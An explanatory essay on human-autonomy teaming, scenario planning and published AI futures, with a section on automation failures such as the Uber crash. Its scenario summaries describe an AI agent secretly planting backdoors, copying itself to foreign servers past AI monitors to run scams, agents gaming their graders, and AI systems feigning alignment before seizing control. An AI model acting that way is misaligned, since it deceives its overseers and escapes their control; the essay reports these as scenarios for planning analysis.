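# Future scenarios for human-autonomy collaboration and what decides their outcomes

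## Automation, autonomy and collaboration: the basic ideas

In human-autonomy collaboration, people and autonomous machines work interdependently towards a shared goal, each with its own role. Pilots work this way with aircraft software, mission controllers with planetary rovers, and programmers with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Most of the vocabulary comes from human factors research, the study of how people perform with equipment, and much of it is older than the machines it now describes. Several of the terms have more than one common meaning, and people often confuse these meanings, so it helps to separate them early.

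Automation is a machine doing a fixed task in a way its designers specified. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its own actions towards a goal, in conditions its designers did not list one by one. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a pilot. He sets heading and altitude on the autopilot with as little thought as he might give to picking a floor in a lift, although his life depends on it. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone as his wingman, because he would have to rely on the drone without being able to verify easily beforehand what it will do.

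Lyons and colleagues say the line between automation and autonomy lies "in the eye of the human beholder", because machines run algorithms in both cases. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats autonomy as a higher level of automation, so the two differ in degree. That is probably the more useful reading, under which a machine is more autonomous if its designers had to foresee fewer of the situations it faces.

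In an imaginary delivery company, one dispatcher supervises 20 drones that make a total of 200 flights a day. The software mishandles 1 flight in 100, meaning it does something a competent person would want to correct. That comes to two flights on an average day. The other 198 need nothing from the dispatcher, but she doesn't know in advance which flights will need her attention.

### What a machine can do and what it may do

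Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that the word "autonomy" covers two different properties. Self-sufficiency is a machine's capability to take care of itself and complete its task without help. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers had considerable self-sufficiency but very little self-directedness. They could do more on their own than NASA allowed, but a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine act freely in a situation beyond its abilities.

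Applied to the delivery company, the combinations look like this:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: drones set off unasked in weather they can't handle | Able drones fly freely, and the dispatcher may not understand what they are doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: the dispatcher more or less flies the drones herself | Under-reliance: able drones wait on the ground for permission |

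Most designers aim for the top right corner, where a machine is both able and free. Such a machine can still be a bad partner if nobody can tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Bradshaw and colleagues call this "strong silent automation", a phrase they borrow from their co-author David Woods.

The two properties also have different origins. Engineers increase a machine's self-sufficiency by building a better machine. Its self-directedness depends on how much authority people give it, meaning the right to decide and act without asking. Either property can therefore change without the other. The delivery company could change a setting to let its drones take off without the dispatcher's consent, and the software would still mishandle 1 flight in 100.

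Self-sufficiency is also relative to a situation. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a home thermostat, which manages its small task admirably in a house and would not do as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. The drones' error rate likewise belongs to the streets and the weather in which the company measured it, and it may be far worse elsewhere. (A sharp fall in performance when conditions leave the range for which engineers built or trained a system goes by the name of brittleness.)

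### In, on and out of the loop

A person in the loop approves each action. In this role, the dispatcher would approve all 200 flights, about one every two and a half minutes over an eight-hour shift. A person on the loop watches and can step in. Here the dispatcher would watch 20 drones on a screen and take over when something looked wrong. A person out of the loop neither approves actions nor watches them as they happen. The dispatcher would instead read the log in the evening.

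Her job on the loop is an example of supervisory control, a term engineers took from studies of factory work. The supervisor sets goals, monitors whether operations are normal, diagnoses problems and intervenes. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), written by a committee of human factors researchers for the US Air Force, stresses that supervisory control never assumed equal participation. Someone has to decide who does each task and who is responsible when the work goes wrong.

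"Out of the loop" has two meanings. It can describe a system designed to run without a person in the loop, such as NASA's Remote Agent software, which was built to direct distant spacecraft because radio signals take too long for people on the ground to deal with an urgent problem. In human factors research, it more often describes a person who is supposed to be supervising but has lost track. Such a person notices a fault late and then takes longer to understand it. She lacks situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A dispatcher whose job is to supervise "on the loop" can therefore be out of the loop in this second sense. It is clearer to use "out of the loop" only for the arrangement and to describe the lost supervisor as someone without situation awareness.

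### Levels of automation and the quarrel over them

Engineers have long wanted to number the many possibilities between a person approving everything a machine does and approving nothing. A level of automation is how much of a task the machine does rather than the person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work to the SAE levels of driving automation, which regulators and industry now rely on.

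AI agents have a scale too. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

1. As an operator, the user directs everything the agent does.
2. As a collaborator, she plans and works alongside it, and can take over at any point.
3. As a consultant, she supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, has failed or is about to do something risky.
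5. As an observer, she can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

Bradshaw and colleagues count levels of autonomy among their seven myths. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had also recommended that the department abandon the debate over how to define them. The argument is that a mission consists of many functions that run at the same time and keep changing, and each can have its own division of labour between person and computer, so one number for the whole vehicle describes none of them properly. The levels also don't form a reliable order, since a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at once. And a scale for dividing up work doesn't help the person and the machine coordinate.

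The National Academies committee sides with Kaber and Endsley, who defend the levels (Endsley chaired the committee). They reply that a taxonomy gives "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that levels can change from one moment to the next, and that designers have to decide who does what in any case. They also cite experiments in which software that gathered and integrated information improved people's awareness and performance. Software that recommended decisions helped when it was right but made people perform worse when it was wrong.

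Those experiments support both sides to some extent. Researchers varied the automation systematically, stage by stage, so the concept of levels is evidently of some use. But they found that the effect depends on which stage of a task is automated, and a single number for the whole system would hide that. Levels seem fine for describing one function at one time, but misleading as a label for a machine or as a scale that developers ought to move up. The delivery company might sensibly let its drones choose their own routes, with the dispatcher as an observer, but make her an approver for landings in a garden where children are playing.

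Mixing up the two senses of autonomy causes trouble here as well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places existing programs at the observer level, including The AI Scientist, which runs research projects. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, follows Jovanović and Campbell in holding that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. These claims are probably compatible. The observer level describes self-directedness, measured by how little the user gets to do, while full autonomy in the ordinary sense would also require an agent to cope with whatever comes up.

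### Is a machine a teammate?

Interdependence makes people and machines a team rather than a user with a tool. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, the psychologist O'Neill defines such a team as people and autonomous agents who depend on one another in both their activity and its outcome, and who pursue a common goal as a collective in which each has a distinct role. The National Academies committee notes that an infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of these is a member of the team. Several people who separately report to one officer and take separate orders are not a team either.

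By that test, the dispatcher and her 20 drones may not be a team. If every drone reports to her and waits for its own instructions, the drones are her tools. They begin to look like a team if a drone with a weak battery hands its parcel to a nearby drone and alerts her that deliveries in the north will run late.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks it is a mistake to call a machine a "teammate". He doubts that designers can build machines that live up to the word, and expects users to be misled and disappointed. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", names that make it clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control.

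The committee accepts that the objection has merit but keeps the word. It points out that military teams already include animals, so a member need not be human, let alone equal to a human in responsibility or authority. The committee treats command as separate from team membership and wants people in command. It also advises against giving AI systems human-like features. It argues that the word is useful because it prompts designers to consider what a good partner has to do, such as anticipating what others need and backing them up. The committee concedes that the AI systems of its day fell substantially short of this.

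Shneiderman is worried about users and the committee is thinking of designers, so both could be right, but the research doesn't settle the question. O'Neill's review found 76 studies of human-autonomy teams. Nearly all were laboratory simulations with student teams formed for the study, and the experimenters did not always establish whether participants saw the agent as a team member. Human-autonomy teams tended to do worse than all-human ones. The National Academies committee describes an experiment that may explain part of the gap. Three-member teams controlled a remotely piloted aircraft, and in some teams software filled one of the roles. The software could communicate in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what its human partners needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the work on each target. Over time the people adapted to the software's way of working,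 and coordination broke down across the whole team.

These studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which may well do better. Even so, "collaboration" is the safer word for the general case, because it requires interdependence but does not imply equal standing.

### Where AI agents stand in late 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from OpenAI, which measures its own agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training and 25% of jobs that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

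The usual measure of such abilities is time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of roughly two or three hours at a 50% success rate for the company's own research work, though this is a rough inference from OpenAI's estimates about itself. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company also cautioned that part of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. A single horizon also hides how much ability varies between tasks such as watching a training run and writing difficult code, much as a single level of automation would.

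People still do most of the choosing and judging. Researchers at OpenAI told the company that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. The staff who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, so the division of work between people and agents is changing here too.

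Supervision is changing along with the work. In February 2026, Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that a typical turn, the stretch of work an agent does before control returns to the user, lasted under a minute. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users tended to stop approving each step and let the agent run, and they interrupted it more often when something seemed off. In the older vocabulary, they moved from in the loop to on the loop. Infobae reports that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run four or more agents at once at peak times, which makes their position much like that of the dispatcher with her drones.

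How dangerous that position is depends partly on coupling, which is how directly and quickly a failure in one part of a system affects others. Two mishandled flights a day do little harm if they happen in different streets and the dispatcher catches both. They do more if the drones are so tightly coupled that one wrong turn sends the neighbouring drones into each other's paths. The danger also depends a good deal on how far she relies on the software. Calibrated trust is reliance on a machine that matches how reliable it is in the case at hand. Overconfidence is belief in a machine's competence, obedience or containment beyond what the evidence supports. If the software marks a route as clear and she accepts this even though the camera shows a crane, she is showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. After some years of watching, she may also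 no longer be able to fly a drone herself. This is an example of enfeeblement, the loss of human skill or influence through long reliance on machines.

Nobody can say with confidence which of these will dominate as machines take on longer and riskier work. Planners therefore write scenarios, coherent accounts of possible futures that help people prepare but are not predictions. Scenarios are built around critical uncertainties, unsettled factors that affect which future comes about. One is whether machines become more self-sufficient faster than people give them authority. The dispatcher's screen and the researcher's four agents are examples of current arrangements, and the question is which choices and conditions lead from them to good arrangements and which lead to bad ones.

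## How scenarios are built and what the published ones foresee

Suppose the delivery company has to decide how many dispatchers to train for 2030. It could ask its engineers how good the software will be by then and plan for that. Or it could describe several versions of 2030, some with good software and some with bad, and look for a plan that would do tolerably well in all of them. Pincombe studied the question for the research arm of Australia's defence department. In *Scenarios for Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2016), he calls the engineers' forecast a predictive scenario and the several versions preparatory scenarios.

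Pincombe considers prediction a poor basis for planning. Planners who predict need a separate scenario for every situation they may face, and each plan is only as good as the forecast it relies on. Enemies, unlike the weather, also tend to change their behaviour to make forecasts wrong. Even experts can predict badly. Around 1895 Lord Kelvin, the president of the Royal Society, declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible.

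People who write preparatory scenarios need to know less. Planners at the oil company Shell wrote some before the 1973 oil shock. They did not foresee the embargo, but they had prepared the company for a medium-term squeeze on supply, which was useful whatever the cause. Such planners still need the right list of critical uncertainties, because the list limits the futures they will consider.

### Asking experts which uncertainties matter

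The usual way to draw up the list is a Delphi survey, a series of anonymous questionnaires in which experts see a summary of one another's answers and can change their own. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer used it in 1951 to get experts to estimate how many bombs a war would require. At the delivery company it might go like this:

1. Thirty people who know the business answer an open question, each on their own: what could most change the work of drones and dispatchers by 2030?
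2. The organisers sort the answers into a dozen factors and send the list back. Each person scores every factor from 1 to 9, once for how much it matters and once for how uncertain it is.
3. The organisers report the middle score and the spread for each factor. The panel members comment, and revise their scores if they like.
4. The organisers repeat this until the scores settle, which usually takes at least three surveys in all.

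Whether rivals will stop having people approve flights might score 8 for importance and 7 for uncertainty, so it goes on the list. The price of batteries might be just as uncertain but score only 2 for importance, so the company can leave it off. Anonymous scoring matters because a junior dispatcher would otherwise have to contradict the head of operations in front of everyone.

The result depends heavily on who is on the panel. Pincombe and his colleagues asked 93 experienced officers from every corps of the Australian Army and 25 staff college students to identify the critical uncertainties in future land warfare. Pincombe also polled some eight-year-old boys, who had equally definite views and expected nuclear-powered tanks with rotating flails and genetically engineered octopuses. A Delphi survey of the boys might also have reached a consensus, so consensus alone doesn't show that a panel's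 forecast is sound.

A panel may be unable to reach a consensus about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes a tournament in which specialists and people with excellent forecasting records argued about the risks of AI for months, and the two groups still disagreed substantially at the end. Such disagreement would be a serious failure in a survey meant to produce a forecast, but it matters less to a scenario writer, who only needs the panel to agree on which factors are important. A factor whose value informed people still dispute after months of argument is an excellent candidate for a critical uncertainty.

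### Combining them in a grid

Planners can turn the list into futures with morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed. They write down each factor's possible values, form every combination, remove the combinations that contradict themselves, and develop a few of the rest into stories. The delivery company has three factors with two values each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. "Brittle" software here means software that does well in ordinary weather and badly in storms.

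| Row | Software | Who launches a flight | Competition | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reliable | Dispatcher approves each one | Weak | Keep |
| 2 | Reliable | Dispatcher approves each one | Strong | Strike out |
| 3 | Reliable | Drone decides | Weak | Keep |
| 4 | Reliable | Drone decides | Strong | Keep |
| 5 | Brittle | Dispatcher approves each one | Weak | Keep |
| 6 | Brittle | Dispatcher approves each one | Strong | Strike out |
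| 7 | Brittle | Drone decides | Weak | Doubtful |
| 8 | Brittle | Drone decides | Strong | Keep |

Analysts normally check pairs of values rather than whole rows, because one impossible pair rules out every row that contains it. This doesn't reduce the work in a grid this small, which has 12 pairs and only 8 rows. But with six factors of three values each, analysts check 135 pairs instead of 729 rows.

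The one pair that fails here is human approval of every flight and strong competition. If a dispatcher approves every flight, the company can't fly more often than she can approve. A rival whose drones launch themselves has no such limit, so under strong competition the company would have to give up approval or lose its customers. That removes rows 2 and 6. This reasoning rests on a belief about markets, not a rule of logic. If the law required every delivery company to have a person approve each flight, both rows would be possible again.

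Row 7 is harder to judge. It combines brittle software, self-launching drones and weak competition, and every pair passes because any two of these can occur together. If managers who are in no hurry let poor software fly unsupervised, it is probably because they think it is good. That belief isn't one of the three factors, and a planner who struck out row 7 as unreasonable would remove the possibility of overconfidence from the company's scenarios without noticing. Adding the belief as a fourth factor doubles the grid to 16 rows.

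The company can then test a plan against the rows it has kept. Suppose the plan is for drones to launch themselves with one dispatcher on the loop. Let *f* be the number of flights an hour and *e* the share that the software mishandles. If the dispatcher needs ten minutes to correct a mishandled flight, she can correct six an hour, so the plan works on average as long as *f* × *e* ≤ 6. On an ordinary day, 25 flights an hour and an error rate of 0.01 give her one problem every four hours. A storm that raises the error rate to 0.2 gives her five an hour, which she can just manage. If strong competition has also doubled the number of flights, the same storm gives her ten an hour and four of them go uncorrected, although she could have handled either change alone.

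Pincombe defines a feasible scenario space as the set of conditions in which a given capability succeeds at an acceptable risk. Here, it consists of the values of *f* and *e* for which the plan works. He also distinguishes robust options, which can handle every scenario without changing, from plastic ones, which can adapt to every scenario. Keeping three dispatchers on every shift would be robust. Training the office staff to dispatch and calling them in before a storm would be plastic and much cheaper, but it would depend on someone checking the weather forecast.

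Governments do much the same on a larger scale. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six critical uncertainties into five stories. Even with two values each, six uncertainties allow 64 combinations, so a great deal depends on which ones the writers choose to develop. GO-Science deliberately left policy responses out of the stories so that officials can add one and see what it changes.

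### Who writes the published futures, and why

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) describes only the future that its author, Mica Endsley, hoped for. Endsley was the service's chief scientist until shortly before it came out, and she later chaired the National Academies committee on human-AI teaming. In the vision her successor summarized for Congress that November (U.S. Air Force, 2015), airmen and machines share goals and an awareness of the situation, and they easily pass responsibility for tasks between them as the mission changes.

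One of Endsley's examples, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomous Horizons*, is an uncrewed aircraft that escorts a crewed fighter and carries extra weapons. The human flight leader aims those weapons with the sensors on his own jet, so he still decides what to hit. Endsley thought this was five to ten years away. She also wanted remotely piloted aircraft to be able to continue their missions if the link to the ground broke. This example is less comfortable because no one can approve anything while the link is down, so someone has to decide beforehand what the aircraft may do.

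In her vision, the outcome depends on how well people and machines work as a team, and the U.S. Air Force's *AF releases vision for development of autonomous systems* reports that she urged developers to concentrate on this. The advice is useful, but nobody can test a plan against the vision because it doesn't cover what happens when the teamwork fails. It also assumes that the Air Force hands over authority deliberately. In the First World War, air forces developed aircraft faster than anyone would have chosen in peacetime, and real or imagined necessity could also hurry the handover to autonomous machines.

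Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, set out in *Advanced AI* to provide the alternatives that Endsley's vision lacks. They used expert consultation and morphological analysis to develop five scenarios, which they place on two axes: how fast AI progresses and how few organisations develop the most advanced systems. Each scenario starts from four assumptions, runs year by year from 2025, and then splits into two endings. They drew on earlier scenario work, including Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways that climate scientists use.

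*AI 2027*, which former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is closer to a predictive scenario, since it began as their best guess at what would happen. It follows one imaginary American company month by month as its AI systems take over AI research, and it too has two endings.

### What turns the outcomes

Each scenario by Özcan and colleagues has two endings that diverge from the same series of events. Comparing the endings therefore shows which factor the writers thought decisive.

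In The Plateau, a more capable model leads to a worse ending. Progress slows because developers run out of good data, and agents learn to trick the software that grades them. In 2027 a company called FrontierAI makes one last enormous training run. If it disappoints, investors flee and everyone else gets time to adapt, with doctors learning to cross-check the AI's recommendations. If it succeeds, a rival matches it within months and lets anyone download its own model, with safeguards meant to stop people from retraining it for harm. A research collective removes those safeguards by December 2027. Hackers then use the model against small firms and town governments that had ignored the warnings, and nobody can recall it because it is already on thousands of computers.

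One of The Plateau's starting assumptions, that agents struggle with long tasks, has aged badly. OpenAI's real agents appeared to handle them much better in late 2026, according to the company's figures.

Diplomacy contains the most detailed account of a machine that escapes its supervisors. FrontierAI uses its agent, Nova, to improve the company's cybersecurity, and Nova secretly builds backdoors into the company's systems. The backdoors go unused at first, because every session starts a fresh copy of Nova with no memory of the others. Then FrontierAI gains millions of users and rents less secure computers from other companies to serve them. One user keeps demanding quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of the backdoors, copies itself to rented servers abroad and starts making money through scams. The AI systems meant to monitor it fail to detect this. By the time researchers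 at a small nonprofit recognise Nova's writing style in the scam messages, the copies have made about $140,000.

The money is trivial, and the shock persuades governments to cooperate. The outcome then depends on whether researchers can tell what an AI system is really doing. In Licensed Utopia, they find a way in 2029 to detect deception inside a model, and a treaty follows that requires companies to hold a licence and submit to inspections. In Unstable Pause, the newest systems stop reasoning in text that people can read. The United States and China have banned the public release of more capable models, so academics and foreign safety institutes can experiment only on old ones. By 2031 both governments, each afraid of the other, are running the new systems again in secure facilities.

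In Arms Race, the outcome depends on how much time leaders have to respond. The United States and China each build military AI in secret, and neither can verify what the other has. China proposes a pause, the United States refuses, and a month later China moves against Taiwan. In the Hot War ending, China lands troops. Both sides have automated much of their command, so retaliation follows within seconds, with little human review. In the Multipolar World ending, China blockades the island instead, and the United States responds with a 72-hour ultimatum. The military AI is presumably much the same in both endings, but three days give frightened leaders enough time to bargain, and they agree to a truce that places foreign auditors in each other's data centres.

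The machines in Big AI are good but imperfect, and people continue to supervise them. By the middle of 2027, three American companies have roughly 85% of the world market. In The Agent Economy, these companies simply get rich. AI agents do about 40% of the country's cognitive work by 2029, people oversee the critical decisions, and many graduates can't find jobs. In Silicon Blackmail, the companies discover they can threaten to leave. The European Union weakens its data rules because European firms can't function without the agents, and American states face the same threat over their hiring and lending rules. No machine has failed or disobeyed anyone, but a person may be in the loop for every action and still have no say over the terms on which the companies supply the machine.

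In the two Take-off scenarios, AI systems take over AI research, and safety researchers can only keep up by using AI tools they don't fully understand. By 2030 the systems run whole organisations. People still hold the top jobs, but in practice they approve whatever the AI recommends because they have learned that it is nearly always right. In The Cognitive Revolution, the systems more or less look after human welfare. In Loss of Control, they only pretend to until 2032, when they kill or blackmail dozens of leaders and then build a joint successor that has no use for most of the Earth's inhabitants.

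People seem to behave identically in both endings until it is too late to change the outcome. The endings differ in the machines' goals, which nobody can inspect. If any human decision mattered, it came in 2027, when FrontierAI executives dismissed a small team's suspicion that the models were only acting as the evaluators wished. The careers of the people who raised the suspicion suffered.

*AI 2027* has two endings, and a human decision determines which one follows. Researchers at its fictional AI company find evidence that their best system is working against them, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using the system, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, shuts the system off and builds replacements whose reasoning people can follow.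 Humanity survives, though a handful of people end up with extraordinary power.

The table shows the worse ending of each pair. It also includes Endsley's vision, for which the failure would be the one she was trying to prevent.

| Future | Who holds authority | What fails | What could have changed the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Autonomous Horizons* | Airmen, who pass tasks to machines and take them back | Teamwork, if developers neglect it | Machines that share their goals and their view of the situation with the crew |
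| Decentralised Mayhem | Whoever downloads the model | Safeguards against retraining | Keeping the model closed, or heeding the warnings |
| Silicon Blackmail | Three companies | Governments' power to regulate | Other suppliers, before firms came to depend on these three |
| Unstable Pause | The American and Chinese governments | Researchers' ability to read the AI's reasoning | Access to the newest models for outside researchers |
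| Hot War | Largely automated command systems | Time for people to review a strike | A way to verify a pause on military AI |
| Loss of Control | AI systems, behind human figureheads | Detection of hidden goals | Taking the suspicions of 2027 seriously |
| *AI 2027*, the race ending | A small committee, then the AI | The committee's willingness to stop | A vote to slow down |

Simple breakdowns are almost absent from the right-hand half of this table. In Loss of Control and the race ending, the trouble comes from machines that are too capable, and in Silicon Blackmail the machines more or less do as they should. This is not evidence about the real future, because the Centre for Future Generations chose the scenarios in *The future of AI* partly for being diverse and thought-provoking, as it explains on the study's web page. A story about an agent that mangles invoices in unusual formats provokes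 little thought, even if most companies will have to deal with that kind of failure.

### What scenario writers miss

On 8 June 1940 two German battleships sank the British aircraft carrier HMS Glorious in the Norwegian Sea during her fourth mission to northern Norway. The German ships had left Kiel four days earlier. The pattern of German radio traffic suggested they were at sea, but the British ignored it. Glorious had no aircraft on patrol and no lookout in the crow's nest.

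Pincombe tells the story to warn scenario writers about critical uncertainties they haven't noticed. A plan can be robust against every value of every factor on the list and still fail because of a factor that isn't on it. He suspects that this is the biggest problem with the method, and leaves open whether software could search for the missing factors, perhaps by trying to wreck the plans. The example doesn't fit perfectly, because the evidence about the German ships was available and nobody used it. Pincombe also points out that people often have enough information but aren't asking the right question. He passes on the advice to put most of one's resources into avoiding unacceptable outcomes, and to keep looking for evidence that one is wrong.

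Experts choose the listed factors and judge their likely range from experience, which may be too narrow. In the South Australian town of Tanunda, May temperatures have never gone below −2.1°C or above 28.9°C. A machine that works across that range may still fail elsewhere in Australia, where the records are −23.0°C and 50.7°C. Planners can check whether an option is robust only within the range they have seen.

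A story with names, dates and sums of money feels more likely than a bare statement, although every added detail makes it less likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Loss of Control needs at least five things to happen: AI takes over AI research, the systems acquire hidden goals, nobody detects them, the systems gain control of vital infrastructure, and they manage to cooperate with each other. If, for illustration, each of these had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Further details, such as a human population of 220 million in 2196, make the full scenario even less likely.

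The arithmetic is a reason to take the general version of a danger more seriously than a particular story about it. "An AI system gets out of its developer's control" covers Nova's escape and many other possible escapes. Someone who has read about Nova may watch for cryptocurrency scams and miss an escape that looks different. Pincombe similarly objects that scenarios built as a chain of causes and effects can make early warning signs seem more useful than they are.

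Sarma and colleagues see more value in storytelling. They note that novelists wrote about cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed, and think narrative may be better than extrapolation at preparing people for a sharp break in a trend. They may be right, but people remember the novels that predicted correctly, and a great many others did not.

Their review is mostly about quantitative forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Scenario writers rely on those forecasts for their dates, so the forecasts' many weaknesses affect the scenarios too. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a track record at predicting it, and an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines found that experts did no better than anyone else. Single teams produce most of the influential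 models, and other researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results. Tests meant to measure progress stop being informative within a couple of years, because the best systems all score near the top or have seen the questions in training.

Wording can strongly affect both forecasts and policy recommendations. In one survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a large gap for such similar milestones. In war games in 2024, the policies that players recommended varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

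Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that scenario writers can easily treat as one: an AI system first has an ability, companies put it to regular use, and society changes as a result. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they adopted electricity. In Take-off, companies get a system in November 2028 that could replace most office workers, and by 2030 AI is running entire organisations. Adoption might happen that quickly, since software spreads faster than electric motors and a capable enough AI could help with its own adoption. But the scenario depends on this speed, which the published storyline presents as a given.

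Language models wrote most of the prose in RAND's review, and human researchers directed them, checked the facts and corrected the drafts. The researchers caught wrong dates and citations to papers that did not exist. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but conceded that different models might share blind spots. The review isn't a systematic survey of the literature, and it leaves out the scenario of a long stagnation in AI, which Özcan and colleagues work out in The Plateau.

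### Tests for plans, not forecasts

Scenario writers usually answer most of these complaints by saying that scenarios are for testing plans. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes them as a tool for finding a course of action that can withstand a range of conditions, and adds that they "are not predictions". Sarma and colleagues compare scenario writing to defence planning, in which planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. On this view, an unlikely scenario is useful if it exposes a weakness in a plan. The crew of Glorious needed a lookout in the crow's nest, which would have taken almost no effort, whether or not they knew how likely it was that German battleships were nearby.

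The reply works well for cheap precautions but less well for expensive ones, since no government can prepare for all 64 combinations, and choosing five of them requires some judgement about likelihood. Sarma and colleagues want scenarios to be plausible, consequential and demanding, and calling a scenario plausible is already a rough judgement of its probability. They acknowledge that mistakes here can do harm, since money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones, and rules written in haste can favour large companies or delay useful defensive tools.

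How one judges *AI 2027* depends on whether one reads it as a forecast or as an aid to planning. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. That revision counts against the scenario as a forecast. For planning, it suggests that a committee that might one day have to decide whether to shut down its best system has three more years to work out who gets to vote. Forecasts can also change what happens. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became a target that the whole industry planned around, and a widely read story about a race with China might encourage the race.

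Forecasts would be more useful to planners if they showed what the planners' own choices would change. A dispatcher who hears that there is a 20% chance of a serious collision this year still doesn't know whether adding a second dispatcher would make it 5% or 19%. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions like this and tie them to scenarios. They also recommend that governments agree in advance on developments that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or that automate more than half of AI research. They don't want the response to be automatic, because it is hard to judge what a threshold means before anyone has crossed it. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single result led to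 a dramatic change in policy.

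## How automation fails outside its design conditions and how failures spread

The published scenarios rarely include ordinary breakdowns, though these have the longest record of any kind of failure. Many happen in the same way. Engineers build or train a machine for a range of conditions, conditions move outside that range, and the machine doesn't detect the change and keeps doing what would have been right before. Suppose the delivery company's drones use a map from March, and in June builders put up a crane beside the canal. A drone plots the shortest route that would have been safe in March, follows it accurately and hits the crane.

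*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) calls such machines literal-minded, after a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950. They act on a model of the world and can't detect whether it fits their actual surroundings, which makes brittleness harder to spot than a plain breakdown. The dispatcher knows when a motor fails because the drone comes down, but the drone with the old map shows a normal status on her screen until it hits the crane. Woods and his colleague Sidney Dekker call the dangerous version "strong and wrong". People give more authority to more capable machines, so the damage is greater when the model doesn't fit.

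On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigators' reports let Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, set out what the software did in the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected her, then switched between classing her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
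| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", treated her as a stationary object and adjusted its course slightly |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle, registered an emergency, and held off for a second in case it was a false alarm |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm for the human operator, and did not brake hard |

Whenever Uber's software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to consider that a pedestrian might cross the road away from a crossing. The one-second delay was meant to prevent needless emergency stops, and the engineers relied on the operator to prevent imminent crashes. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The police calculated that Herzberg needed time to walk another 2.1 feet to avoid the car.

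Most of these rules had a sensible reason behind them, but together they produced a car that tracked a woman for five seconds and then hit her. Conditions outside a machine's design can still be common on the street. Uber's cars had driven this circuit about 50,000 times, and their operators regularly encountered people crossing where they shouldn't.

### Learned systems and missing context

Hand-written software can be brittle. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes how eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line for the first time. The date line was well known, but testing hadn't revealed how crossing it would affect the code. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples, adds another difficulty because engineers often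 can't tell what the program has learned.

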